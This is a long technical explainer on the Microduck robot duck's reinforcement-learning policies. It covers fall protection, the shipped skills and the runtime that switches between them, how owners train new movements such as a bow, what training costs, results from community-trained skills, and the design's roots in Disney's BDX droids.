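Their reward subtracts points for the square of the contact force on each part of the body, so doubling the force quadruples the penalty. The penalty is also weighted by part: 1 for the pelvis and legs, 2 for the elbows, 3 for the shoulders and 4 for the head, where earlier experiments had caused the most damage. The reward for reaching the chosen pose starts at zero and increases during the fall, so softening the impact takes priority at first.

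In simulation, the policy produced much lower average and peak forces than freezing the joints, letting them go limp or lightly damping them. The team then tested whether the policy could protect a battery on the robot's back. With equal priority for all parts, the force on the battery stayed below 3,322 newtons in 95 per cent of falls. Giving the battery five times the priority of other parts reduced that figure to 811 newtons, and in most falls nothing struck the battery. However, the robot reached its chosen pose less accurately.

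The tests on the real robot were less systematic. The researchers pushed it with a stick and filmed it falling into ten different poses. The same robot survived all the experiments without noticeable damage, but the team reported no success rate and did not measure impact forces on the hardware. The method also relies on other software to detect when a fall has begun.

Training took 75,000 iterations, or about 48 hours on one graphics card, compared with 6,000 iterations for the independent Microduck walk described earlier. A Microduck would gain less from this training because its falls release so little energy. Its head would be the obvious part to protect, since it contains one of the two motion sensors.

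*Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) combines softening the fall, handling the impact and standing up in one policy. The policy also uses a depth camera to adapt the robot's recovery to the ground around it, which Microduck's blind policies cannot do.

### What is public about Microduck's recovery

Pollen Robotics says Microduck can get up from "many common falls" but has not listed them. Its product page describes one case, from flat on its back to standing, and Popular Science reports seeing the same movement in the promotional videos. Getting up from a soft cushion or with a leg caught under furniture would be a harder test. RemiFabre's fall counts do not measure how often the robot can get up.

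Pollen's training code has also had a branch, or separate line of development, named "protective_fall". Its only public trace appears to be the record of a test policy, *new_velstand_test*, that the developer apirrone posted on Hugging Face. The shipped policies came from an earlier software project by the same developer. The record describes a gait that runs until told to stop, and lists the branch and code version. It gives no test results and does not explain the branch's purpose, so it is not evidence that Microduck has learned to fall softly. The developer exported the policy from code with changes that are missing from the recorded version, so that version alone may not be enough to reproduce it.

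## The other skills and how the robot switches between them

Pollen Robotics trains Microduck's remaining skills in the same twin as walking and getting up. The skills differ mainly in the command the policy receives and the reward used to train it. Walking lasts as long as the user wants, while a kick is over in a moment, so the robot needs ordinary software to start each policy and choose the next one.

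### Sitting down and reaching for the floor

One of the 13 command numbers sets whether the robot should sit or stand. Seeed Studio offers this task to owners as a template for any movement between two commanded states. The policy needs no clock because it can act on the command and the current joint positions. If the command is to sit and the legs are straight, it lowers the body, and once the joints reach the sitting pose, it holds them there. Training would have to change the command at unpredictable moments, because a user may press the button again when the robot is halfway down.

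Touching the ground with the beak is harder to specify, because the robot goes down and comes back up in one movement. While it pauses with its beak on the floor, the 48 numbers that describe its body are the same whether it has just arrived or should be rising. The policy therefore receives a phase, *p*, which runs from 0 at the start of the movement to 1 at the end. The software converts the phase into two numbers, cos(2π*p*) and sin(2π*p*). The values in the table are for a movement in which the robot takes as long to go down as to come up.

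| Phase | Cosine | Sine | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Standing |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | On the way down |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | Beak at the floor |
| 0.75 | 0 | −1 | On the way up |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Standing |

The cosine is the same on the way down and on the way up, so the sine is needed to distinguish them by its sign. Sending *p* itself would also distinguish them, but *p* would jump from 1 to 0 whenever the movement restarted, even though the robot is standing at both values.

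According to Seeed Studio, the task consists of a descent, a hold, a rise and a recovery, and the reward includes a score for how closely the joints follow a target pose. This is closer to the hand-written timetable of angles than walking is. The developer chooses the pose and the timing, and the policy learns to follow them without falling over. The phase advances at a fixed rate, so if someone nudges the robot during the descent, the policy can correct its balance but can't pause the phase while it does so.

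The policy has no information about the object on the floor. It brings the beak down in roughly the same place each time, so someone or something has to put the robot in front of the sock first. It does not close the beak either. q2p confirms in the notes to *beak-throw*, a user-made skill for throwing a ball, that the 14 actions control the body and head, while the robot's software opens the mouth at set phases of the movement.

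### How much the beak can lift

The beak can lift about 100 g. Popa (2026) reported this figure in *Hugging Face is selling a $399 robot duck with open-source software* for The Next Web, citing Santiago Pavon of Pollen. Some other reports give 800 g, almost certainly from misreading Pollen Robotics' press kit. Its quick facts print "800 g" above the words "To pick up", but the specifications further down give the robot's weight as under 800 g, so the 800 g must be the weight of the duck itself.

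The motors could not hold up 800 g anyway. An object of that mass hanging 10 cm in front of the joint at the base of the neck exerts a torque of 0.78 Nm on the joint, but the strongest version of Microduck's servo stalls at 0.52 Nm. A 100 g object in the same place exerts 0.10 Nm.

Balance also limits how heavy an object the robot can hold. If the beak is 10 cm in front of the feet, a 100 g object moves the combined centre of mass forward by about 11 mm. An 800 g object would move it by 5 cm, which is probably beyond the toes of a robot this small. The policy receives no measurement of the load, so it can detect a heavy object only from its effects, such as a neck joint that stays further below its target than usual.

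### Kicking a ball without seeing it

The kicking task uses a ball 70 mm across that weighs 15 g, slightly larger than a tennis ball and about a quarter of the weight. The left and right legs have separate policies. Neither policy receives the ball's position, so each has to learn a swing that works for a ball in the expected place. If training moves the ball around slightly, the policy cannot adjust to each position and can at best learn one swing that works well on average.

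The ball is light, so hitting it barely disturbs the robot's balance. If the ball rolls away at 1 metre per second, the impact slows the robot by only about 0.02 metres per second, which is less than the gentlest push (0.03 metres per second) in the training of HannesVonEssen's running policy. Standing on one leg while swinging the other will disturb the robot much more than hitting the ball.

Aiming depends entirely on where the robot stands and which way it faces. If a narrow toe strikes the ball 5 mm to one side of its centre, then without friction the ball leaves at an angle whose sine is 5/35, or about 8 degrees, and is 14 cm off line after 1 metre. A broad, flat toe would reduce this error, but a robot facing 5 degrees away from the goal would still miss by 9 cm over the same distance.

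Either the person with the game controller or a program that finds the ball with the camera has to line up the shot. Both rely on the walking policy to approach the ball, and it is imprecise over a few millimetres. At 0.1 metres per second, a step lasting a third of a second covers 3 cm, nearly the ball's radius. A program cannot simply command a very low speed. *quackd* (Rok, 2026), the notes to an unofficial control program for Microduck and other robots, reports that one of Pollen's walking policies does not move the robot at all in MuJoCo if the commanded speed is below a minimum.

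The ball-chasing demonstrations in *MicroDuck Cloud Policies (official ONNX used in duck_play demos)* run the standing policy before a kick to let the robot stop and settle.

### Rolling over the head

Pollen's developers call the forward roll "roulade", the French word for it. Seeed Studio recommends this task as the template for fast, dynamic movements.

Many of the rules used for walking would prevent a roll. A penalty for tilting grows as the robot leans forward, and a rule that ends the attempt after a fall would stop every roll before the robot was upside down. Rewarding only the final standing pose would also fail, because the robot could earn the reward without moving. The reward has to count the rotation as well as the landing, and probably has to limit the impact on the head.

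The gravity numbers in the observation are a good measure of progress through the roll. They start at 0, 0 and −1, become 1, 0 and 0 when the robot faces the floor, 0, 0 and 1 when it is upside down, and −1, 0 and 0 when it is on its back, then return to their starting values. Progress through the roll is easier to measure than progress through a pause with the beak on the floor, because each angle occurs only once. The exception is the final pose, which has the same gravity numbers as the start. The observation also includes rotation speed, which distinguishes the two poses because the body is turning quickly by the end.

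### Skating on wheels without motors

Microduck's skates have no motors, so each wheel in the twin is a hinge that turns freely. Seeed Studio tells developers to leave these hinges out of the policy's actions, along with the extra hinges for backlash.

A wheel rolls easily forwards but grips sideways. If the robot turns a foot outwards and pushes against the floor, the grip acts along the wheel's axle, and part of it drives the robot forward. With the foot turned by 20 degrees, that part is sin 20°, or 34 per cent, so a grip of 2 newtons would accelerate a 780 g robot at about 0.9 metres per second squared. Human skaters use the same technique. To do this, the leg needs a joint that turns the foot. A policy trained to walk would be of little use, because it relies on a foot staying in place on the floor.

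Speed is also harder to control on skates. A walking robot's joint movements indirectly indicate its speed, but the joint sensors don't measure the wheels, so a robot gliding steadily with still legs produces the same observation as one standing at rest. A skating policy can learn how hard to push for a given command on an average floor, but it can't directly measure the resulting speed.

### Seven moves in nine files

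Pollen Robotics' product page advertises "7 trained moves" and seven policies, but describes only six: walking, sitting and standing, kicking, grabbing, skating and getting up. Hugging Face lists nine policy files, and Seeed Studio also counts nine. Counting the two kicks as one move and the two skating files as another would give seven.

| File | Movement | Move |
|---|---|---|
| alpha_walking | Walking, probably with recovery from falls | 1 |
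| alpha_stand | Standing, with adjustable body pose | 2 |
| alpha_sitstand | Sitting down and standing up | 3 |
| alpha_ground_pick | Touching the ground with the beak | 4 |
| ball_kick_left, ball_kick_right | Kicking | 5 |
| roller, roller_crouch | Skating, and crouching on skates | 6 |
| roulade | Forward roll | 7 |

Another way to reach Pollen's count is to add the forward roll to the six moves on the product page. Hugging Face copied the roll's file from a different version of the older software than the other eight files, so the roll was probably a late addition. Pollen does not appear to have explained its count, but no advertised movement is obviously missing from the files. Getting up has no file of its own, probably because the walking file covers it.

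Rok reports that robots with a current release now walk using velstand.onnx, which replaced alpha_walking.onnx after that list was written. The new name matches the VelStand training task, further evidence that a single policy handles both walking and recovery.

The nine files total 6 MB, an average of about 0.67 MB each, so the networks are probably a little smaller than the 0.8 MB example from mjlab.

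### One cycle of 20 milliseconds

The runtime is the software that connects these files to the robot. Its main program, robotd, runs in the background from the time the robot starts. Gear Live reports that the developers wrote it and its companion programs in Rust, a programming language often chosen for software that must be both fast and reliable. Fifty times a second, the runtime goes through the same cycle:

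1. It reads the motion sensor and the angles and speeds of the joints.
2. It builds the observation by combining these readings with the previous actions and the current command.
3. It runs the active ONNX file, which turns the 61 numbers into 14 actions.
4. It adds each action to that joint's angle in the HOME pose and sends the resulting target to the servo. It also stores the actions for the next observation.

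If the user pushes the stick forward for a speed of 0.3 metres per second, the first command number becomes 0.3 and the other 12 stay at zero. The servos move towards the resulting targets until new ones arrive.

The third step takes very little of that time. A network with 200,000 weights needs about 200,000 multiplications per decision. The processor's cores run at 1.8 GHz, so at one multiplication per tick, one core could do this in about 0.1 milliseconds. Even if the real calculation took ten times as long, it would use a twentieth of the cycle. The delays of 15 to 30 milliseconds used in training presumably allow mostly for communication and the servos' response.

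A safe runtime also needs to check the targets before it sends them. In each of 50 simulated throws, q2p's policy output a target angle beyond the strict joint limits, typically by 0.75 radians (43 degrees). The version of the runtime supplied with that skill limits such targets to angles the joint can reach, and q2p calls this mandatory.

### Why all the policies share one format

The runtime builds the same observation for every policy, and every policy file returns actions for the same 14 joints in the same order. To change from walking to kicking, the runtime only has to pass the next observation to a different file. The networks keep no memory between cycles. The only record of the recent past they need is the previous action, which is in the observation and has the same meaning for every policy because all of them measure actions from HOME. The runtime can therefore switch policies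 between any two cycles.

Most skills use only part of the command. HannesVonEssen's running policy, for example, doesn't use the four numbers for the head or the six for the body. The runtime must still send ten zeros in their place, because the meaning of each input to a neural network depends only on its position. If the runtime left out the head numbers, the body numbers would move into their positions and the input would no longer contain 61 numbers.

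The values have to be zero because that is what the policy received in training. The training program changes each weight in the first layer in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a weight whose input is always zero keeps its random starting value. A stray number in an unused slot would be multiplied by these random weights and alter all 14 actions.

### Scaling the inputs

The 61 numbers have very different ranges. A joint might turn at several radians per second, while the gravity numbers never exceed 1. Training works better if typical inputs are of similar size, so the program converts each number *x* into

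(*x* − average) / spread,

using the average and the spread (the standard deviation) of that number during training.

Suppose that the forward gravity number had an average of 0 and a spread of 0.05 while the policy learned to walk. If the robot tips forward by 10 degrees, the number is 0.17, and the conversion turns it into 3.5 before it reaches the network. Without the conversion, the network would receive 0.17, which in training corresponded to a lean of half a degree. The policy would then correct too little, and the robot would fall over.

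Each policy needs its own averages and spreads. During a forward roll, for instance, the same gravity number goes from 1 to −1, so its spread is much larger than in a walk. If the runtime stored the scaling separately, it would have to swap in the right 61 averages and 61 spreads at every switch. Because each ONNX file stores the scaling with the policy's weights, the runtime can send every policy the same unprocessed readings. This is why Seeed Studio tells owners always to use the project's own export program, which adds the scaling to the file.

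Scaling makes stray numbers in unused slots more harmful. An input that was always zero has no spread, so programs usually add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.01, a stray 0.4 would reach the network as 40.

### When one policy can take over from another

The shared format lets the robot switch policies at any moment, but the robot may then be in a state that was absent from the new policy's training. If a user triggers a kick in the middle of a stride, the kicking policy may start with the robot's weight on the wrong foot. The joint targets can also change abruptly. If the last walking action for a knee was 0.4 and the first kicking action is 0.1, the knee's target moves by 17 degrees in one cycle.

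The notes for shared policies therefore give a starting pose, usually standing, and specify whether the policy is perpetual or episodic. A perpetual policy, such as neil-jo's walk, runs until the user or another program stops it. An episodic policy, such as neil-jo's 4-second bow in *polite-bow*, runs for a fixed time and finishes in a standing pose.

A timer can trigger the change back. In q2p's throwing skill, the runtime switches to the standing policy after 2.4 seconds. In Seeed Studio's simulated demonstration, control returns to standing after a short movement, or to walking if the user is commanding a speed. A timer is simple, but it runs out whether or not the robot has completed the movement. If someone knocks the duck over during a bow, the next policy starts with the robot on the floor, and a policy trained only to stand will do little to get it back up.

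### Rejecting the wrong file

An earlier prototype's observation had the same 48 numbers for the body but only three for the command: forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Its policies therefore take 51 inputs, while the current runtime always builds 61. Both kinds exist as ONNX files, and a user could easily install an old one.

The runtime compares the file's dimensions with its own when it loads the policy, before the robot moves. For an old walking file, it reports "observation width is 51, expected 61". It then continues its cycle and holds the robot's pose, so a bad file doesn't make the duck collapse. According to Hugging Face, the check has already caught one such mix-up with a clear error message. Without it, the robot might have moved in ways nobody could explain.

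Checking the width is only a basic test. A file exported without its scaling would pass because it still has 61 inputs and 14 outputs. A policy trained with two joints in the wrong order would also pass, as would one that measures its actions from a different standing pose. Running the exported file in the simulator first would expose many of these faults, which is why Seeed Studio's checklist for new movements includes a rehearsal.

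The runtime's settings assign a policy file to each role, such as walking or standing. Pollen names its files after these roles rather than training runs, so it can replace the walking policy without changing the settings on every robot.

### What ordinary programs do

Microduck can follow a laser dot, although none of the nine policies learned to do so and none receives camera images. A conventional program can find the dot in the picture, calculate its direction and send a command to the walking policy. If the dot is 20 degrees (0.35 radians) to the left, for example, the program might multiply the angle by 2 and command a turn of 0.7 radians per second. As the robot turns, the angle and the command both shrink.

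Training a single network to do the whole job would take much more computation. Even a black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels contains 4,096 numbers, compared with 61 in the current observation, and the computer would have to draw a new picture for each of thousands of simulated robots. Keeping the tasks separate also makes faults easier to fix. If the duck turns the wrong way, a programmer can correct one line of code, although if it trips while turning, somebody probably has to train the walk again.

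The same division applies to other features.

| Learned policy | Ordinary program |
|---|---|
| Balancing and stepping at a commanded speed | Turning the position of a stick or a laser dot into that speed |
| Lowering the head to the floor and rising | Opening and closing the beak |
| Swinging the leg | Finding the ball and choosing when to kick |
| Completing a short movement without falling | Starting it when the user presses a button or holds up a tag |

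Pollen Robotics also says the robot can react to its surroundings. These reactions can combine existing skills without new training, as long as a program can recognize the situation and choose a suitable command.

Rok's program lets a large language model choose one skill at a time. The user types a goal, such as finding a ball and kicking it. The model chooses a movement, then uses the camera's picture to choose the next. For Microduck, it chooses only among ready-made skills, and the policies set the joint angles. With a fixed script in place of the language model, the program found and kicked the ball in 10 of 10 trials in a simple cartoon simulator. It also succeeded in 10 of 10 trials in MuJoCo with one of Pollen's walking policies, but not every repeat of that test reached 10 of 10. By late September 2026, the program had not controlled a real Microduck.

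## How owners train new skills and what they have achieved

Owners can write ordinary programs that combine the shipped skills in new ways, but they have to train a new policy for any movement that none of the nine shipped policies has learned. A bow is a good first project because it is slow, keeps both feet on the floor, and is similar to the shipped skill of touching the ground with the beak.

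### Teaching the duck to bow

Seeed Studio's tutorial uses a bow as its worked example. To make it, the owner copies the training task for touching the ground and gives it a new timeline. A finished bow published by neil-jo lasts 4 seconds, and the table spreads Seeed Studio's timeline over the same length of time.

| Phase | Time | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 1.0 s | Going down |
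| 0.25 to 0.55 | 1.0 to 2.2 s | Holding the bow |
| 0.55 to 0.85 | 2.2 to 3.4 s | Coming back up |
| 0.85 to 1 | 3.4 to 4.0 s | Steadying upright |

Next, the owner sets the joint angles for the lowest point of the bow. Seeed Studio suggests −0.20 radians for the hip pitch, 0.30 for the knee and −0.10 for the ankle in each leg, with the neck at 0.35 and the head at 0.20. In the split pose described earlier, hip plus ankle minus knee was zero, which kept the soles flat with the trunk upright. Here it is −0.60 radians in each leg, so the feet can lie flat only if the trunk leans by 34 degrees.

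That lean is a large part of the bow, and it depends on the signs of the angles. Designers often mirror a robot's left and right joints, so a positive angle swings one leg forwards and the other backwards. If Microduck's hips, knees and ankles work this way, the suggested numbers would make the trunk lean forwards over one foot and backwards over the other. Seeed Studio says the angles are only a starting point and tells owners to check the signs and look at the pose before training.

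The target also has to move smoothly between standing and bowing. A common formula for this is

*s* = 3*u*² − 2*u*³,

where *u* is the share of the descent that has passed and *s* is the share of the distance that each joint should have covered. A joint that has to turn 20 degrees in one second then moves at most 0.6 degrees per control cycle. If the owner simply switched from one pose to the other, the target would jump the full 20 degrees in one cycle, and the policy would earn the most reward by jerking after it.

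### Choosing the rewards

Seeed Studio recommends combining several rewards to teach the robot to bow. One is for how closely the joints follow the moving target. Another is for lowering the head, so that a policy can't score well by getting every joint roughly right without bowing. Others cover foot contact and sideways balance, and penalties discourage collisions, hard impacts, jerky actions and joints near their limits.

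A reward for staying upright is also useful, but only near the end of the movement. The tilt penalty from the walking example, with its assumed weight of −1, would deduct about 0.32 points per second from a robot leaning 34 degrees. If it applied during the hold, training would favour a shallower bow.

As with walking speed, the formula for the pose score can be strict or lenient. Suppose eight joints each have to move 0.2 radians and the score is exp(−*e*² / *D*), where *e*² is the sum of the squared errors. With a lenient *D* of 1, a robot that never bows still scores 0.73 during the hold. With a strict *D* of 0.05, it scores 0.002, but small first movements towards the bow barely raise the score. Seeed Studio therefore starts with a broad pose reward and adds stronger rewards for the hold and the return once the robot has found the movement. Its own split task also includes a score based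 on the plain size of each error, which improves at the same rate however far the joint is from its target.

### From a short test to the robot

Before any training, the owner runs one simulated robot with random actions and watches for feet that start inside the floor, joints that bend the wrong way, and attempts that end immediately. The owner then runs a short training test with 64 robots for five iterations to check that the program doesn't crash or produce invalid numbers. At 24 steps per iteration, this gives the policy about two and a half minutes of simulated practice in total, far too little to learn a bow.

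The real training has three stages. In the first, the robot starts from an easy position with few disturbances, so it can discover the movement. In the second, the owner strengthens the rewards for holding the bow and recovering from it. In the third, the owner adds varied starting positions, changes in floor friction, pushes and loose gears. Seeed Studio's example uses 2,048 robots and 2,000 iterations. If each iteration has 24 steps, that comes to about 98 million decisions, or 23 days of continuous practice. This is a sixth of the experience in Duck Together's walking run.

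The owner then watches the trained policy in the simulator, exports it as an ONNX file and runs that file in the simulator as well. The owner has to extend the demonstration program to trigger the bow from the keyboard. If everything works, the policy is ready to try on a robot.

neil-jo's *polite-bow* shows how little remains for the next person to do. One command downloads the policy and installs it under a name, and a second makes the robot perform it. But neil-jo gives no success rate and reports no test on a real Microduck. neil-jo also exported the file from training code with unsaved changes, so other owners can run the bow but may not be able to reproduce its training exactly.

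Seeed Studio published no results for its bow either. The new movement it trained and exported was a front-to-back split, which lasts six seconds. With 2,048 simulated robots and 1,000 iterations, the ducks stopped falling late in training and completed attempts of 600 steps, or two full splits. Seeed Studio had first tried to make the robot balance on one leg, then switched to the split as the more feasible task. However, RemiFabre's *flamingo-cycle* describes a policy that balances on one leg in simulation, lifting either foot about 9 cm and holding it there for 10 seconds or more.

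### Where a beginner is likely to go wrong

Many mistakes in this process produce no error message. A wrong sign on a joint or a reward still defines a valid task, but not the one the owner intended. A beginner may also see the total reward rising and let the run continue for another hour when the duck is only learning to stand still more smoothly.

The command slots can also cause problems after training. In *microduck-swing*, HannesVonEssen trained a Microduck to pump a swing with its head and legs. The policy has the standard 61 inputs, so it would pass the runtime's check on the number of inputs. But the three inputs that normally carry the commanded velocity now describe how the body has turned relative to its starting position. A standard walking program would fill them with a velocity, which the policy would treat as the robot's orientation.

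With HannesVonEssen's running policy, a lower speed command doesn't reliably limit how fast the robot runs, because training rewarded forward progress even when the speed differed from the command. HannesVonEssen warns owners not to start a hardware test at the 2.2 metres per second used in simulation.

Developers share checkpoints so that others can continue their training, but opening one can also put the owner's computer at risk, because the usual file format can run hidden code. HannesVonEssen tells users to load checkpoints only from sources they trust.

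### Where to run the training

Pollen Robotics says that owners can retrain every behaviour on their own computer. In practice, the computer needs a suitable Nvidia graphics card, because Microduck's training software gets its speed from simulating thousands of robots on the card. Owners without one have several alternatives.

| Route | Published example | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own Nvidia card | Walk, 6,000 iterations on an RTX 5090 | 1 hour 59 minutes | The card and electricity |
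| Hugging Face Jobs | Walk, 4,000 iterations | Not published | $0.40 to $40 an hour, depending on the hardware |
| Google Colab, a service that runs programs through a web browser | Walk, 4,000 iterations | Not published | Not published |
| Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots | Split, 1,000 iterations with half the usual number of robots | Not published | The board and electricity |
| Apple laptop, with an independent project | Backflip | Not published | No rental |

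The time for the RTX 5090 comes from Duck Together.

Renting a graphics card to train a single skill is cheap. Hugging Face's *Pricing and Billing* lists the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card of the same generation as the RTX 5090, at $2.75 an hour. If it trains as fast as the RTX 5090, Duck Together's walk, which took two hours to train, would cost about $5.50. The bow would take about 20 minutes and cost about 90 cents, so ten failed attempts would cost about $9. The cheapest card, a T4, costs $0.40 an hour, but it saves money only if training takes less than about seven times as long as on the RTX PRO 6000.

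Hugging Face charges by the minute and requires a positive credit balance. By default, it stops every job after 30 minutes. A run at Duck Together's speed would complete only about 1,500 of its 6,000 iterations in that time, so the owner has to set a longer limit at the start. The machines' storage is temporary, so the training program should upload its checkpoints before the job ends. Pollen's $119 developer pack includes some Hugging Face credit, but the product page doesn't specify how much.

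A Jetson lets the owner train at home without a desktop graphics card. Seeed Studio tested the process on an Orin NX board with 16 GB of memory, according to its *Microduck RL on Jetson*. The company sells these computers, so it has an interest in showing that they are suitable. It doesn't publish training times, which a buyer would most need to compare buying a Jetson with renting.

Memory and heat limit how many robots a Jetson can simulate. Seeed Studio suggests trying 4,096 robots first, then 2,048, 1,024 and finally 512. On an 8 GB board, it recommends starting at 1,024. Each iteration with 1,024 robots collects a quarter of the experience it would with 4,096, unless the owner makes each robot take more steps.

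Apple laptops can play back policies from Pollen's training code, and both q2p and RemiFabre give instructions for this on macOS. The independent project lets owners train on the laptop itself, but its developers tell users not to put its policies on a real robot. An owner can use it to learn about rewards and simulation, but it covers only the first of Pollen's four steps, training in the twin.

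### Copying an animated clip

The laptop project's backflip also specifies the movement differently. A developer who wrote the rewards from scratch would have to give points for jumping, turning backwards and landing, without letting the robot earn most of them by throwing itself on its back. Early in training, random twitches would almost never produce a complete flip, so the program would get little information about how to improve.

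With imitation, the developer supplies an animated clip that gives the position of the body and the angle of every joint at each moment. For Microduck, a two-second clip with one pose per control cycle contains 100 poses, or 1,400 joint angles, whereas the developer specifies only one pose and a timeline for the bow. At each step, the program compares the simulated robot with the matching pose in the clip, typically using the same kind of formula as the bow's pose score.

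A robot that copies only the first tenth of the clip gets more reward than one that copies nothing. Developers often start some attempts in the middle of the clip, for example with the robot upside down in the air, so the policy can practise landing before it has learned to take off. Developers may also end an attempt once the robot's movement is far from the clip, to avoid spending training time on a robot that has already fallen.

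The clip replaces much of the work of designing rewards, but someone still has to animate it, and the animation may break the laws of physics. Training can find the closest movement that the simulated motors allow. If the simulated motors are stronger than the real ones, the real robot may not be able to perform that movement.

A rough estimate suggests that a backflip would be very hard for Microduck. If it uses the M288 servo, scaling the servo's top speed from 5 volts to a full battery's 8.2 volts gives about 17.7 radians per second. If its thighs and shins are each 5 cm long, its legs could then lengthen at 0.63 metres per second when the knees are at a right angle. A jump at that speed would raise the robot 2 cm and keep it in the air for 0.13 seconds, so it would have to spin at almost eight turns a second to complete the flip before landing. A physical Microduck would probably have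 to do most of the turn while touching the floor, as it does in the forward roll. The faster but weaker M077 servo might change these figures.

### What users have trained

Developers began sharing new skills soon after the launch. The name of q2p's training run for the ball-throwing skill includes the date 1 September 2026, five days after Pollen presented the robot. Some policies come with detailed results, while others have only a name and an install command. For example, apirrone describes *basketball_walk* only as a gait.

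| Skill | Published by | Result in simulation | Test on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | HannesVonEssen | 508 of 512 robots stayed up for 10 seconds | None |
| Pumping a swing | HannesVonEssen | 71 of 100 trials passed every check | None |
| Standing on one foot | RemiFabre | Fell in 2 of 24 random trials | None |
| Walking on rough ground | RemiFabre | Got over 2 cm stairs and a 9-degree slope | None |
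| Throwing a ball | q2p | 50 of 50 throws passed | None |
| Front-to-back split | Seeed Studio | No falls late in training | None reported |
| Bow | neil-jo | No figures | None reported |
| Backflip | Independent laptop project | Trained in simulation | Developers advise against it |
| *basketball_walk* | apirrone | No figures | None reported |

RemiFabre and apirrone in the table are not ordinary owners. They trained these policies in branches of Pollen's own code repository, so both probably work for the company or closely with it.

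HannesVonEssen trained a policy for running. When commanded to run at 2.2 metres per second, the simulated robots averaged 1.65, which is about four times the normal walking speed and more than six times the robot's own height every second. The policy also coped with loose gears, although HannesVonEssen had left them out of its training. In a test with this looseness, called backlash, 98.8 per cent of the robots lasted the full 10 seconds.

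It is much worse at steering. At the end of the run, the robots faced, on average, 60 degrees away from their intended direction. A robot that turned steadily by that amount while covering 16.5 metres would finish almost 8 metres to the side of its intended path, so a real robot would need a lot of space or a program that corrects its course.

Motor speed may be another problem on hardware. While a foot is on the ground, it has to move backwards relative to the body as fast as the robot moves forwards. If Microduck's legs are 10 cm long and only the hip moves them, the hip has to turn at 16.5 radians per second for the robot to travel at 1.65 metres per second. This is close to the estimated top speed of an M288 on a full battery with nothing attached. The knee and ankle can contribute to the movement, and the simulation includes the motor's voltage limits, but the motors may have little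 speed to spare for catching a stumble. HannesVonEssen lists impacts, flexible gearboxes and sustained motor temperature among the remaining concerns.

On the swing, the robot's best attempt is a poor guide to its reliability. In the published video, it swings through 173 degrees, so the cords are almost horizontal at both ends. The median over 100 trials was 163 degrees, but 29 of those trials failed at least one check, for instance because a cord went too slack or stretched too far. A real version of the swing would need a special seat, two 38 cm cords and a rigid frame.

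q2p's 50 successful throws also need some context. The policy throws a 3 g ball about 53 cm, and a throw passed if it went at least 50 cm forward and no more than 20 cm to the side. The ball stays in place partly because of soft pads in the simulated beak, which an owner would have to build and fit to the real one. q2p tells owners to make the first physical attempt with an empty beak, over a padded floor, with eye protection and a stop command already typed.

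Real Microducks also appeared in a more recent demonstration at Nvidia's GTC conference in Berlin. Rojas (2026) reported in November, in *A two pound robot duck ran 4,096 parallel practice sessions*, that Nvidia had adapted an existing walking policy to ramps and obstacles using 4,096 simulated robots on an RTX PRO 6000. Rojas describes the result as a policy for perception as well as movement, which would distinguish it from Microduck's blind policies.

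On stage, three of the four robots immediately fell over, and the fourth needed encouragement. A couple managed a somersault, and one got up after a fall and returned to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. This appears to be the first public count of falls by real Microducks. It is a poor result, but with only four robots, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. Rojas doesn't specify which policies the robots were running. The sitting and somersaults resemble skills that ship with the robot, so the falls may have little to do with Nvidia's new policy.

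### Can a beginner train the robot?

According to Popular Science, the makers say that even owners with beginner-level programming skills will be able to train Microduck and learn more about how AI training works. Fried describes a narrower audience, AI developers who want to teach the robot new tricks. Both descriptions can be right, because some training tasks are much harder than others.

Installing someone else's bow takes two commands and no programming. Retraining an existing skill also mostly means copying commands, once the software works. *Microduck flat-walking PPO* records a personal study run in which a learner installed the simulator, trained the standard walk and exported it. The run succeeded as an exercise in understanding AI training, though the resulting walk was too slow. The learner measured the error and stated that nobody had run the policy on a robot.

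A beginner could probably also change an existing skill, for example by making the bow deeper or holding it longer. Inventing a new one is much harder. Even for a simple bow, the owner has to write a new task in Python, register it with the training program and perhaps add new reward functions. It is harder still to work out why the robot moves badly with a policy that scores well. The owner also needs experience that a tutorial can't fully supply to decide which constraints to relax and when to restore them, as HannesVonEssen did for the running policy.

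None of the published notes on new skills identifies its developer as a beginner, so it remains unproven that beginners can train original movements. But the makers have removed several obstacles. A failed experiment costs cents and breaks nothing, the tutorial provides templates for most kinds of movement, and owners who get stuck can look at other people's training code or ask for help in Pollen's online community. Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, described robots like Microduck to Bloomberg as playful and educational. A class may learn more from comparing a bad reward with the bad movement it produced than from seeing a perfect bow.

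AI tools could make the programming even easier. In Nvidia's demonstration, AI agents planned the training workflow. If an agent can also write the task and its rewards, the owner mainly has to describe the movement and judge the result. The owner would still need to notice when the duck leans the wrong way or slams its head down, and decide whether the policy is safe to try on a real robot.

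## Origins, openness, price and deliveries

Microduck's joint layout and its use of a separate policy for each kind of movement go back to a larger robot that Disney developed for live shows. Two hobbyists then built a miniature version for about $400, and one of them almost certainly works on Microduck.

### Disney's droids and a home-made copy

The BDX droids are two-legged Star Wars characters that appear at shows and conferences, where an operator steers each one by remote control. They came out of Disney Research's work on walking robots and reinforcement learning. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (Grandia, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a droid with five joints in each leg and four in the neck and head, the same numbers that Microduck's policies control. Like Microduck, the droid has no ankle joint to tilt the foot sideways, so Disney rounded its soles to let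 the foot roll.

Disney's robot is 66 cm tall and weighs 15.4 kg. A Microduck enlarged to that height with the same proportions would weigh about 14 kg, so the two have a similar build. Disney's strongest motors deliver up to 34 Nm, which scales down to 0.65 Nm at Microduck's weight and height. Microduck's servos can probably reach that on a full battery. But a small body topples faster, so its joints need to turn faster. Disney's 20 radians per second scales up to about 32, nearly twice the estimated top speed of an M288 servo.

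Disney's animators design the movements first, and the policy earns reward for imitating them closely. Grandia and colleagues distinguish perpetual motions such as standing, periodic motions such as walking, and episodic motions of a fixed length. They train a separate policy for each and switch between policies while the robot operates. In the notes to shared Microduck skills, "perpetual" and "episodic" have much the same meanings. Unlike Microduck's walking policy, Disney's follows a repeating clock signal that keeps it in step with the gait the animators designed.

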